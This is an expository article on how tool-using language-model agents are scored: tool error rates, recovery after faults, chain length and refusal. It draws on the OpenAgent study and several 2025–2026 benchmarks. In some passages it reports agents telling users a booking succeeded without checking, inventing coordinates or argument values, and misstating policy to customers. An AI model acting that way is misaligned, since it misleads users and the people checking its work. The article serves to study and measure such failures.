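# Evaluation metrics for tool-using language model agents: error, exploration, efficiency and refusal

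## How a tool-using agent works and what its record lets us count

A tool-using agent is a language model running inside a program that carries out actions the model requests in text. The model writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. The function may be a database lookup, a calculator, a web search or a booking system. The program runs the function and adds the result, called an observation, to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call. Researchers call the full ordered record of one run a trajectory; engineers also say transcript or trace.

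The program logs every call, so evaluators can score more than the final answer. They can measure how often calls fail, whether the agent tries something else after a failure, how many calls it makes, and whether it declines a task that is impossible with the available tools. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed one score of each kind in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, a study of agents whose environment changes after training. They named this problem OpenAgent and presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

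### One run, call by call

The appendix to the OpenAgent study includes a short trajectory. A user gives the phone number 00001433 and asks where the place with that number is. The agent has twelve tools, none of which turns a phone number into a location. It calls `caller_id_lookup` with the number and gets back the name of the place, a random string of letters. It writes that it has no direct tool for finding the location, then calls `search_map_coordinates` with the name and gets back the coordinates 116.445179, 39.953269, which it gives as its answer.

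In the tool set built by Lv and colleagues, a place can be identified by its name, coordinates or phone number. The tools can look up coordinates from a name, a phone number from coordinates, and a name from a phone number, but they can't do the reverse. An agent therefore needs at least two calls to get from a phone number to coordinates.

In their notation, q is the user's query, a₁ is the first action and o₁ is the observation that follows it. Before its third decision, the agent has the history h₃ = (q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂), and its policy, π, assigns a probability to each possible next action given that history. After the action, the program appends the new call and its result to the history, and the cycle repeats. The observation from step two therefore remains in the input at steps three, four and five, so an agent that mistakes an error message for a result will keep basing its actions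 on that mistake.

*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) divides each step more finely, into a thought (the agent's written reasoning about what to do), the tool the agent picks, the input it passes and the observation it gets back. A program can count the tools, inputs and observations, but a person or another language model has to read the thoughts.

### What one can count

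Suppose the coordinates tool in the phone-number task had been broken. The agent calls it and gets an error, then repeats the call exactly and gets the same error. It then gets the coordinates from `lookup_location_latlong`, a spare tool that does the same job. The user receives the same answer as in the original run. (This second run is invented, though the OpenAgent tests include a spare tool of that name.)

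| Count | Run as printed | Run with a broken tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 2 | 4 |
| Failed calls | 0 | 2 |
| Repeats of a failed call | 0 | 1 |
| Distinct tools | 2 | 3 |
| Agent turns | 3 | 5 |
| Final answers | 1 | 1 |
| Refusals | 0 | 0 |

Each row depends on a rule the evaluator has to choose. A "repeat" might mean the same tool with the same arguments, or the same tool with any arguments. A "failed call" might mean only a call that returns an error message, or also one that returns nothing useful. The definition of a turn also varies between studies. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) treats each turn as one call to the language model, while *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) adds up everything the agent reads, writes and communicates. The OpenAgent instructions allow one tool per turn, so a run that ends in a separate answer has one more turn than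 it has tool calls. This relationship doesn't hold in settings like that of *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), where the agent also exchanges messages with a simulated user.

Some counts require a list of correct calls as well as a log. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* compares the agent's calls with such a list. It reports the share of required tools the agent found by searching, the share it then invoked, and the share of required calls it made with the right arguments. An agent that finds every tool but fills in the wrong arguments scores well on finding tools and badly on using them, which is more informative than a single mark for a wrong answer.

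Refusals are harder to count than tool calls because an agent can word a refusal in many ways, or partly decline and then offer a guess. Lv and colleagues used a second language model, Doubao, to classify from the interaction history whether the agent had refused, so their refusal count depends on Doubao's classifications.

### Why final success hides how a run went

Evaluators usually score an agent by its final result. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, compares the final state of a database with the state that a correct sequence of calls would have produced. This is more reliable than trusting the agent's own report. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that tells the customer the flight is booked, where the evaluator should check whether the database contains a reservation. But the check gives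 only a pass or a fail, and Cao and colleagues point out that a success after twenty turns gets the same score as a success after three.

An agent can succeed at most of its tasks and still make invalid calls in nearly every run. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' runs and used fixed rules, not a language-model judge, to mark the first call that the environment could not execute because an argument was malformed, a record did not exist or an earlier step was missing. One of their agents, built on Llama-4 Maverick, drew up a plan and followed it without any check. It succeeded on 148 of 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Only 10 of the 200 runs had no invalid calls, and all 10 succeeded. The other 138 successes, 93% of the total, came in runs with an invalid call.

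They then added a step that checks the plan before the agent acts. Final success rose from 74% to 79%, which looks like a modest improvement. The share of runs without any invalid call rose from 5% to 88%. Anyone choosing between the two agents on success alone would think them nearly interchangeable, and would be wrong wherever a bad call costs money or changes a record. (Readers who go to that paper should watch the abbreviations. Rezaeian and colleagues use TER for Trajectory Executability Rate, where higher is better, and RR for Recovery Rate. The OpenAgent study uses the same letters for Tool Error Rate and Refusal Rate.)

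A run can also go wrong without any failed calls. Cao and colleagues audited runs by three models on τ-bench and found that between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved a breach of procedure, such as misstating a policy to the customer or ignoring a stated preference. This evidence is weaker because GPT-5, one of the three audited models, judged the breaches, though the researchers also reviewed 131 cases by hand. Still, counting calls can miss errors, because an agent may make every call correctly and then misreport the result.

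Failures are worth checking too. A wrong answer may contain evidence of where the process broke down, as *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) observes of coding agents, and sometimes the grading is wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after the bugs were fixed and it was run in a less restrictive program.

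Anthropic's engineers advise grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took. Agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers had not thought of, so a test that requires particular calls in a particular order will fail good work. This is a sound objection to scoring agents by their resemblance to a reference solution. It applies much less to counting failed calls, since an agent can avoid those on any route. It applies partly to chain length, because an unforeseen route may be longer for a good reason. Anthropic's own sample designs list the numbers of turns and tool calls as metrics to track, separately from the graders that decide whether the agent passes.

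### The OpenAgent experiment

Lv and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent that has learned one set of tools can cope when the tools, or the environment behind them, change. Live services fail at random and change without notice, which would make it hard to tell what caused a drop in score. The team therefore built a sandbox, a local program that contains a database, the tools and the code for calling them.

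The database lists places in Beijing, each with a name, phone number, district, coordinates and category. The researchers replaced the names and phone numbers with random strings and digits, and put different places in the training and test data, so that a model could not answer from memory. Three of the twelve tools are the lookups in the circle described above. Six more return a place's district or category from one of its three identifiers. One computes the distance between two pairs of coordinates, and two return discounted ticket prices, for adults and for children.

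The tasks were made backwards. A starting fact and a target answer were chosen first, then the chain of tools between them was worked out, and finally a language model phrased the problem as a user would. This produced 6,050 training tasks and 880 test tasks, each needing one to six steps. Two-step tasks make up 28.4% of the set, and nearly 40% need three steps or more.

The agent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, small by the standards of 2026. The researchers trained it in two ways:

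- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce example trajectories, here for 800 training steps. All the examples were successful runs.
- In reinforcement learning (RL) the model attempts tasks itself and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward, here for 280 steps using an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. The reward was 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × a score for correct format.

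That reward has no term for failed calls, the number of calls or refusing. If the RL agent does well on any of the four metrics, that is a by-product of learning to give correct answers in the right format.

The accuracies and ratios in Lv and colleagues' appendix imply that, in the unchanged sandbox, the final SFT model succeeds about 82% of the time and the final RL model about 91%, compared with 29% for Qwen before training. The paper describes both methods as converging on near-perfect success, which overstates these rates. Most of its results are drops from the SFT and RL baselines, so the two agents start from different success rates.

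The changes come in four kinds. Changes to queries make the request vaguer or surround it with irrelevant chatter. Changes to tools include renaming them, replacing their names with random codes, keeping a familiar name while altering what the tool does, and reversing which tool depends on another's output. Changes to observations include a new return format, an error message, an empty result, and a message directing the agent to another tool or value. The change of domain alters queries, tools and observations together, moving the agent from address lookup to medical registration while keeping the same chain of steps.

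Failures in a sandbox may be artificial. To test this, the researchers replaced the distance tool with the driving-distance service of Amap, a Chinese map provider, rebuilt the training and test data from its real responses, and retrained both agents. The trends matched those in the sandbox. This check is useful, but it covers only one of the twelve tools, and the researchers still chose which disturbances to introduce.

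### The four metrics

| Metric | Formula | Quality it is meant to measure | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Error Rate (TER) | invalid calls ÷ all calls | Robustness | Lower |
| Active Exploration Score (AES) | e^(−(n_old − 1)), where n_old is the number of repeated invalid attempts | Adaptability | Higher; 1.0 stands for immediate adaptation |
| Average Tool Chain Length (ATCL) | calls on solvable tasks ÷ number of solvable tasks | Efficiency | Lower |
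| Refusal Rate (RR) | unsolvable tasks correctly declined ÷ all unsolvable tasks | Boundary awareness | Higher |

The third column gives Lv and colleagues' interpretation, which is separate from the formula. The four scores come largely from different tests. They report TER mainly for tests where they renamed or disguised tools, AES mainly for tests where a tool returned an error or a redirection, and RR only for tests where they made tasks impossible. They report ATCL for most of the tests on solvable tasks.

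A task is solvable if the request and the working tools together contain enough to reach the answer. Lv and colleagues made tasks unsolvable in two ways. First, they removed a necessary fact from the request, and people checked that the task had become impossible. One example asks for the district of a place without naming the place. Second, they made a required tool return a fatal error when no other tool could replace it.

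A task may still be solvable after a tool returns an error. If the distance tool is down, the agent should use a spare if one is on the list, and otherwise say that the distance is unavailable. The error message may be almost the same in both cases, so the agent has to look at its other tools to know which case it is in. ATCL leaves out unsolvable tasks because a short chain on one of them may mean either that the agent stopped sensibly or that it made up an answer at once.

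### Averaging over calls and averaging over tasks

A failure rate can weight every call equally or every task equally, and the choice can reverse a ranking. For example, agents X and Y each make 2 calls on a short task and 8 on a long one. X has one failed call, on the short task, and Y has two, both on the long task. X's failure rate is lower across all calls (10% against 20%) but higher when the rates for the two tasks are averaged (25% against 12.5%).

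X fails on 1 of its 10 calls (10%) and Y on 2 of 10 (20%), so X looks better. If we instead calculate the failure rate within each task and average the two, X gets 25% (from 50% and 0%) and Y gets 12.5% (from 0% and 25%), so Y looks better. The share of tasks with any failed call, which is the all-or-nothing approach of Rezaeian and colleagues, is 50% for both. The average chain length is also the same, at 5 calls.

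TER divides one total by another, so it averages over calls, whereas ATCL averages over tasks. A six-step task done without wasted calls therefore has six times the weight of a one-step task in TER. If an agent gets stuck and calls a broken tool twenty times on one task, that task can largely determine TER.

Runs with no tool calls are also hard to score, because they add nothing to either total in TER and their own failure rate is zero divided by zero. In the OpenAgent study, for example, one SFT agent was asked for the district of an unnamed place and invented an answer without calling a tool. Rezaeian and colleagues count the missing call as a single action, and treat it as invalid unless the benchmark allows the agent to finish the task without tools.

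## What counts as a tool-call error

The Tool Error Rate (TER) divides invalid calls by all calls. The log shows the total, but the number of invalid calls depends on how the evaluator defines "invalid", and Lv and colleagues don't list what counts. In their printed runs, the agent gets error messages when it calls a tool by the tool's old name, searches for a record that isn't in the database, or sends an outdated verification code. Depending on which of these they count as invalid, two evaluators could correctly report different error rates for the same log.

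### Six ways for a call to go wrong

In the phone-number task, the agent had to get a place's name from its phone number and then the coordinates from the name. Here are some (invented) ways its calls could have failed:

- Malformed syntax: the agent leaves out a closing bracket, and the program can't read the request.
- A tool that doesn't exist: the agent calls `find_place_by_phone`, which isn't on its list.
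- Wrong arguments: the agent uses a parameter name that the tool doesn't have, or the right parameter with a wrong digit in the phone number.
- A call made too early: the agent calls `search_map_coordinates` before it has a name to search for.
- A service fault: the agent's call is correct, but the database is down.
- A valid call to the wrong tool: the agent calls `regional_mapping_by_tel` and gets the district instead of the location.

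Only some wrong arguments produce an error message, so this category needs to be split again. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user asking about Australia. If the agent enters "Australia" as the region, the tool rejects the call because it accepts only abbreviations. If the agent enters "US", the call goes through and returns results for the wrong country. An error count would include only the "Australia" call, although that argument was closer to being right. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of agents whose tool servers change over time, therefore uses separate labels for arguments that break a tool's specification and arguments that fit the specification but mean the wrong thing, such as a wrong date.

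Calls made too early are common in tasks with a fixed order of steps. In *CostBench* (2025), a test of lowest-cost planning, they outnumber calls with wrong tool names or badly formed parameters. In a typical case, an agent searched for candidate locations and then called step 2 of the refinement, skipping step 1, which supplies the input for step 2. An evaluator could also log this as a missing argument. *ToolCritic* (2025), a system for detecting tool-use errors in dialogue, handles such overlap by labelling only the primary error in a turn. Labelling every error would give a higher count for the same conversation.

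It can also be hard to tell whether the model caused an error. A call to a tool that doesn't exist can result from a missing configuration rather than the model inventing a tool. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a case in AutoGen, a framework for running several agents together. A user reported that AutoGen was calling functions that had the names of agents, and the cause was that the configuration linking names to functions was missing. Incorrect documentation can also cause errors. When Xiong and colleagues changed the data types in the tools' documentation, between 20.5% and 24% of runs by each of four models contained arguments that didn't match the true specification. For most of their other changes, that share was below 5%.

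### What published error rates include

*Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) reports separate rates for different faults. The Hallucinated Tool Rate is the share of attempted calls that name an unregistered tool. The Syntax Error Rate is the share that the program rejects for malformed syntax or invalid arguments. The paper also reports an attempt-success gap, which is the percentage of attempted calls that failed to execute successfully, whatever the reason.

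The separate rates are useful because they can move in opposite directions. When Ouajdi and colleagues let a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model reason before acting, the attempt-success gap fell from 18.9% to 6.1%. Calls to unregistered tools fell from 18.1% to 3.2%, but syntax errors rose from 0.5% to 2.6%. Someone who had only the gap would miss the rise. (These figures are averages over tasks. The model without reasoning attempted 7.11 calls per task and succeeded with 5.64, so pooling all its calls, as TER does, would give a gap of 20.7% instead of 18.9%.)

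A cruder method works on the output of any tool. In *LiveClawBench*, Long, Du and colleagues (2026) test personal assistants on jobs such as answering email, shopping and repairing software. Their program searches every observation for standard error words, then divides the number of matching observations by the number of calls in the run to get the errors per call. They describe this measure as a lower bound because it ignores calls that are wrong in meaning, but it can also be too high because it can count successful calls as errors. For example, if an agent opens a log file to find the cause of a crash, the file will probably contain the word "error", and the program will then record the successful call as a failure.

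Older measures were narrower. *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used an Invalid Selection Rate that counts only calls to tools that don't exist. Such calls were a serious problem for open models at the time, with Llama 3 70B at 42%. But even then, the measure barely distinguished the stronger models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model had almost the same rate, 0.54% and 0.56%, while their success rates were 58% and 40.5%.

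| Fault | Hallucinated Tool Rate | Syntax Error Rate | LiveClawBench error-per-call | Invalid Selection Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed syntax | No | Yes | If the output contains an error word | No |
| Tool that doesn't exist | Yes | No | If the output contains an error word | Yes |
| Argument that breaks the specification | No | Yes | If the output contains an error word | No |
| Acceptable argument with the wrong meaning | No | No | Only if the tool returns an error | No |
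| Call made too early | No | Only if an argument is invalid | If the output contains an error word | No |
| Service fault | No | No | If the output contains an error word | No |
| Valid call to the wrong tool | No | No | No | No |

Other papers define errors differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) counts unknown tools, missing or badly typed parameters, incompatible combinations of parameters and any invocation error that the tool reports, and it flags any run with at least one such call. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) also treats an empty result or "Not Found" as a failure, but only if the agent doesn't recover from it. An agent that corrects a bad call would have no failure recorded under that definition, but its TER would still be worse.

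Evaluators who rely on a tool's own error flag are using someone else's definition of an error. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has a single flag for service failures, invalid inputs and violations of business rules. According to its *Errors* documentation, a call to an unknown tool instead produces a protocol error, which is never passed to the model. A count of flagged results would therefore include outages that the agent didn't cause and leave out calls to tools that it made up.

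The Model Context Protocol proposal *input validation errors as tool execution errors*, now final, moved invalid arguments from protocol errors to flagged errors so that the model could read the message and correct itself. An agent making the same calls would have more flagged errors after this change.

### Tool Error Rate in the OpenAgent tests

When Lv and colleagues moved their agents from address lookup to medical registration, they renamed all twelve tools. For example, `caller_id_lookup` became `lookup_facility_by_hotline`. The results below are for medical registration.

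| Agent | TER | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 22.47% | 26.82% |
| SFT after 200 steps | 23.63% | 39.43% |
| SFT after 800 steps | 16.06% | 59.20% |
| RL after 40 steps | 15.77% | 45.11% |
| RL after 280 steps | 7.48% | 87.84% |

The final RL agent has less than half the error rate of the final SFT agent, and its accuracy is 29 points higher. Based on their average chain lengths, the RL agent made roughly 180 invalid calls over 880 tasks, and the SFT agent made roughly 410. Lv and colleagues see this as further evidence that SFT makes an agent depend on the names it saw in training.

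The earlier checkpoints make the link between TER and accuracy look weaker. The checkpoint after 40 steps of RL has about the same TER as the one after 800 steps of SFT, but it is 14 points less accurate. The first 200 steps of SFT raised accuracy by nearly 13 points, while TER also rose slightly.

Another test in the same study reverses the ranking. The researchers renamed only one tool at a time, in one case changing `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`. They report each agent's TER after the change and its ratio to the TER before the change. Dividing the reported TER by this ratio gives an original TER of 17.28% ÷ 35.19 = 0.49% for the final SFT agent and 9.97% ÷ 1.01 = 9.87% for the final RL agent.

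| Name of the ticket tool | SFT: TER | SFT: accuracy | RL: TER | RL: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_adult_cost_by_name` (original) | 0.49% | 82.3% | 9.87% | 91.4% |
| `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` | 17.28% | 66.9% | 9.97% | 90.9% |
| `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` | 4.81% | 78.5% | 10.55% | 87.7% |

With the tool's original name, the RL agent's error rate is twenty times the SFT agent's, yet the RL agent gets more answers right. With the synonymous name, in the last row, the RL agent has more than twice the error rate but is nine points more accurate. The study reports both agents' figures for that row directly, so they need no division. Each agent lost a little under four points of accuracy when the tool got its synonymous name, so neither was clearly more robust to that change as judged by accuracy.

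The agents' different training probably explains part of this. The SFT agent copied successful runs, so it learned to produce clean calls. The RL agent's reward had no term for failed calls, so a failed call that did no lasting harm didn't lower its reward.

(The original rates are less certain than two decimal places suggest. The test in which random codes replaced the names implies 0.25% and 4.3% for the same tool. A table on changed parameters attaches the 0.49% and 9.87% to the distance tool, so one of the tables may have its labels in the wrong order. Whichever tool it is, there is one on which the more accurate agent has the higher error rate.)

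### Ratios to a rate near zero

The ratios in these tables can be enormous. After 200 steps, the SFT agent's TER on the renamed ticket tool was 19.86%, which is 12,830% of its original value of about 0.15%. The increase of almost 20 percentage points is real, but the ratio is so large mostly because the original value was so small.

At that stage the agent made about 1,900 calls over the whole test. If the original rate of 0.15% covers all of them, it represents three failed calls. Two failed calls would have put the ratio above 19,000%, and four would have put it below 10,000%, even with the same response to the new name. If the rate covers only some of the calls, the ratio is based on even fewer failures. When an agent had no failed calls before or after a change, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which the study reports as 100%.

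The ratios also don't reflect how much accuracy the agents lost. The agent with the 12,830% ratio lost less than two points of accuracy when the tool's name changed. After 800 steps of training, the ratio was only 3,519%, but the agent lost 15 points. Reporting both rates, or their difference in percentage points, avoids the inflated figures. For the final agents, the difference was 16.8 points for SFT and 0.1 for RL, which fairly describes how differently they responded to the new name.

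### Wrong calls that return no error

All these rates leave out most silent failures, in which a call returns a wrong or empty result without an error message. If a service starts returning an empty list instead of "Record not found", TER falls, even though the agent is no better and now has less information about what went wrong.

Xiong and colleagues measured how often bad arguments cause no error. They took runs in which an agent had filled in the arguments correctly, removed one detail from the user's request, and ran the agent again. Depending on the model and the detail, between 42% and 59% of the new runs contained arguments that departed from the task. Parameter names that the tool didn't recognise, which do cause an error, appeared in at most 1.3%. The models are old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and the test is hard because an agent can't recover a missing detail that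 the request doesn't imply, though it can ask for it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of such studies, reports the same tendency to make up a plausible value instead of asking.

Two of the printed OpenAgent runs show that the error count can be a poor guide to the quality of the answer. In one, the user asks for the distance between two points but leaves out the second point's latitude. The RL agent copies the first point's latitude, the tool returns 8,311.98 metres, and the agent answers 8,312.0. This answer has no basis, although the agent's one call produced no error. In the other run, the user asks for a district without naming the place. The RL agent searches for a place called "?", gets "Record not found" and answers "Unknown". That answer is acceptable, but the run's error rate is 100% because its only call failed.

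A valid call to the wrong tool also produces no error message. Lv and colleagues tested for such calls by keeping a tool's familiar name, rewriting its description to rule out its old use, and adding a new tool for that use. In one run, the new description of `search_map_coordinates` limited it to the coordinates of the Eiffel Tower. The agent called it for another place anyway and gave the result as its answer.

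The appendix has a separate column for calls to the old tool. For the adult-ticket tool, the figure is 23.35% for the final SFT agent and 4.76% for the final RL agent. In the main text, however, Lv and colleagues describe a sharp increase in TER in this test, so TER seems to cover valid calls to a forbidden tool here and invalid calls elsewhere. The separate column also misses many failures, since the RL agent's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 64.3% even though it rarely called the old ticket tool.

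An error rate based only on whether calls are valid misses failures that involve no bad call, including mistakes in how the agent uses a tool's output. *ToolFailBench* (2026) looks for agents that skip a tool they need, ignore its result or make up information that no tool supplied. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) disturbed different stages of tool use in seven models and found that changes to the tools' output did the most harm.

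Long and colleagues found something similar in assistant tasks where the user leaves part of the goal unstated. The agents carried out a plausible sequence of steps towards the wrong goal. Their average score fell by 17.4 points, but their patterns of behaviour, including error rates, changed comparatively little.

The models that Ouajdi and colleagues trained are an extreme case. They fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter model in two ways. One version learned from the tool calls and final answers in the examples, and the other also learned from the written reasoning. The attempt-success gap was 0.07% for the version trained without the reasoning and 0.05% for the version trained with it. These gaps are equivalent, since a single failed call in 200 tasks would produce a gap of about that size. But the version trained without the reasoning gave a final answer in 86% of tasks, and the other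 in only 17.5%. The latter averaged 6.68 calls per task, with a limit of eight turns, so it probably often kept making valid calls until it ran out of turns. Before fine-tuning, the model had a gap of 0.07% and answered 53.5% of tasks, so training with the reasoning cut the number of answers by about two thirds while leaving the error rate about the same.

The opposite can happen when an agent searches more widely. Huang and colleagues gave DeepSeek's chat model a method that explores a tree of possible calls and backs out of unsuccessful branches. Its success rate rose from 40% to 55%, while its Invalid Selection Rate rose from 0.56% to 16.87%. (In that study, success means that the agent used all the required tools, which is easier for an agent that tries more of them. The method also used more than twice as many tokens.)

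### How a wrong argument spreads

An early mistake does more harm than a late one, because later calls take their arguments from earlier results. Suppose a user gives a place's phone number and asks how far the place is from a known point. The agent needs three calls, to get the name, the coordinates and the distance. If it mistypes a digit and the resulting number is unassigned, the first call returns an error. The agent can then correct the number and finish with one failed call out of four, a TER of 25%. If the mistyped number belongs to another place, all three calls succeed and the TER is zero, but the agent reports the distance to the wrong place.

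Longer chains of calls are more likely to include a wrong argument that the tool accepts. Suppose each call has a 5% chance of containing one, independently of the others. A two-step task then has about a 90% chance (0.95²) of avoiding the error, and a six-step task has about a 74% chance (0.95⁶). TER is zero in both cases because the tool accepts the wrong arguments.

An error message can also lead to a silent error. In another OpenAgent run, the SFT agent has to find the distance from a pair of coordinates to a place called kkiybhpg. It calls the coordinates tool by its old name and gets an error. Instead of looking for the new name, it calls the distance tool with coordinates for kkiybhpg that neither the user nor any tool has provided. TER counts the call with the outdated name, which was harmless by itself, but not the call with the invented coordinates.

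In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, more than half of the failed runs had more than one kind of argument failure. Missing arguments, unrequested extra arguments and badly formatted values tended to occur in runs where the arguments also departed from the user's task. The researchers call this a transfer effect, but their evidence is a correlation, and a vague request could cause several failures at once without one leading to another.

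Catching this kind of error requires comparing what the calls achieved with what they should have achieved. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) compares the changes an agent made to its environment with the changes the task required. It has a separate category for runs in which the agent used the right tools in the right order but wrote the wrong values, such as the wrong date.

### What the rate can support

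TER is good evidence of how well an agent adheres to an interface if the evaluator excludes service faults. Lv and colleagues don't report it for the tests in which they broke a tool, which is sensible because the agent could not have known that its first call to that tool would fail. In the medical domain, where all the tools worked but had new names, the RL agent's TER was 7.48%, against 16.06% for the agent it was compared with, so it was better at calling the renamed tools.

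Robustness is how much of an agent's performance survives a change, so measuring it also requires the agent's performance before the change and a check of its answers. In the medical test, which measured accuracy before and after the change, the final RL agent kept 96% of its original accuracy and the final SFT agent kept 72%. These figures support the claim that RL was more robust there, even without TER. When the ticket tool was given a synonymous name, the two agents lost about the same amount of accuracy, but comparing their error rates would have made the SFT agent look much more robust.

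A high error rate can matter even when the agent's answers are right. A failed lookup in a sandbox wastes a fraction of a second, but if the agent pays for each call or edits live records, a 10% error rate may be reason enough not to use it.

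## What agents do after a tool fails

After a tool fails, an agent can miss the failure, notice it and repeat the same call until it runs out of turns, or switch to another tool and finish the task. Many robustness tests combine these outcomes into a single score. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), for example, had an agent fill gaps in plans such as course timetables and rejected 10% or 30% of its tool calls at random. The agent's average reward fell, and fell further at the higher rate. But the reward alone can't show whether the agent missed the errors or noticed them and couldn't work around them.

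Longer tasks are more likely to include a wrong argument or a rejected call, so an agent can lose more reward on them even if it handles each failure as well as it does in shorter tasks.

### Four measures for one failure

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected one fault at a time and measured separately whether the agent noticed the fault, whether it replanned, whether it recovered, and how much extra effort it used. The 24 tasks come from the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and use simulated environments such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. Kraishan tested six models, with one reasoning model and one ordinary "instruct" model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The reasoning models deliberate at length before they act.

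Each model attempted each task twice under five conditions, one of them without a fault. The Claude pair then repeated everything with an extra line in the prompt, which brought the total to 1,920 trials. The four faults were:

- Timeout: the call returns a timeout error.
- Missing tool: the tool disappears from the agent's list, and a call to it returns a message that it is unavailable.
- Schema drift: the tool rejects an argument as unknown, as if someone had renamed the parameter.
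- Silent corruption: the call succeeds but returns a wrong value. A number moves by 20% to 60%, a list loses an item, or a field changes.

The first three are explicit failures and the last is silent. Kraishan excluded the 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Noticing | What the agent writes next treats the result as a problem |
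| Replanning | The first action after the fault differs from the failed call in its tool or its arguments |
| Recovery | The environment ends in the same state as in the model's own fault-free run of the task |
| Extra effort | Steps in the run, minus the model's average number of steps in fault-free runs of the task |

To measure recovery, Kraishan compares every public field of the environment's final state with the same field after the fault-free run. The agreement A is the fraction of fields that match, and a run counts as recovered only if A = 1, so an agent that gets nine of ten fields right has not recovered.

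Comparing a model with itself avoids penalizing it for failing to recover on a task it couldn't do in the first place. It also counts the model as having recovered if it reaches the same wrong state both times.

Replanning is harder to interpret. The sensible response to a timeout is often to repeat the call, which counts as no replanning. After silent corruption, an agent that has noticed nothing simply goes on to the next step, and this counts as replanning because the next call is different. (The Active Exploration Score in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* is meant to quantify how actively an agent explores after a failure, so it is closer to replanning than to noticing or recovery.)

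### Noticing a failure

| Condition | Noticed | Recovered | Extra steps | Reached the 15-call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | +0.01 | 23.2% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | +0.53 | 24.8% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | +1.47 | 29.3% |
| Schema drift | 91.2% | 59.2% | +1.85 | 31.7% |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | +0.56 | 25.9% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of explicit failures and 58.8% of silent ones. The three explicit faults call for different responses, but agents noticed all three at rates within one percentage point of each other. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message rather than to the content of the result.

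The 26.8% in the first row is a false-alarm rate, the share of fault-free trials in which the agent treated the result of a successful call as a problem. If agents raised false alarms at the same rate in the corrupted trials, then they reacted to the corruption in only about 44% of the trials without a false alarm ((58.8 − 26.8) ÷ 73.2). The same correction gives 88% for explicit failures, so the gap between the two kinds of failure widens from 32 points to 44.

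A language model judged whether the agent had noticed a fault, without being told whether there had been one. It agreed with a human on 86% of 92 trials, which is good enough to support a gap this large but not differences of a few points.

Among trials with the same type of fault, agents had higher odds of recovering when they noticed the fault (odds ratio 1.51). When Kraishan also held the model fixed, the ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant. Without these controls, agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. That comparison is misleading because the fault agents miss most is silent corruption, which seldom changes the final state.

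Corrupted tool output seldom changes the environment's final state because agents often just report the wrong value to the user. Suppose a user asks how much fuel a car has, and the tool returns a number that is 40% too high. The agent reports that number, but the simulated car is unaffected, so the run counts as recovered. A recovery score based on the environment's state therefore needs a separate check of what the agent told the user.

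The extra prompt line asked the two Claude models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. It made no measurable difference. The models noticed 60.6% of silent failures without the line and 59.6% with it.

### Recovery against a fault-free baseline

Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs that end in different states may both be correct. For example, an agent that picks at random between two equally good flights will pick a different one on a second run half the time.

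The recovery rate after a timeout was 59.6%, less than 4 points below the fault-free rate. That difference is within the variation between runs, and most of the shortfall from a perfect score occurs even without a fault. The same is true of schema drift and silent corruption. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%.

The fault-free rate also differs greatly between models, which affects how they compare. In the paired fault trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning recovered 68.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 recovered 42.1%. Claude looks far more robust. But its fault-free runs agreed 84.4% of the time, and DeepSeek's agreed 41.7%, so Claude fell about 16 points below its baseline and DeepSeek didn't fall at all. (DeepSeek's end states vary so much that this measure would hardly register a moderate loss.)

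A fault can add steps without clearly reducing the recovery rate. Schema drift added the most steps, 1.85 per run, but its recovery rate stayed close to the baseline. Agents also called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the type. They repeated the same arguments three times in only 0.8% to 1.8% of trials, so most of these repeated calls were attempts to correct the call. An evaluator who counts any repeated use of a tool as a loop would find more than ten times as many loops as one who requires identical arguments.

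### Reasoning models

Kraishan paired each reasoning model with its instruct counterpart on the same task and fault. Across 450 pairs, the reasoning models detected failures 9.3 points less often and replanned 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

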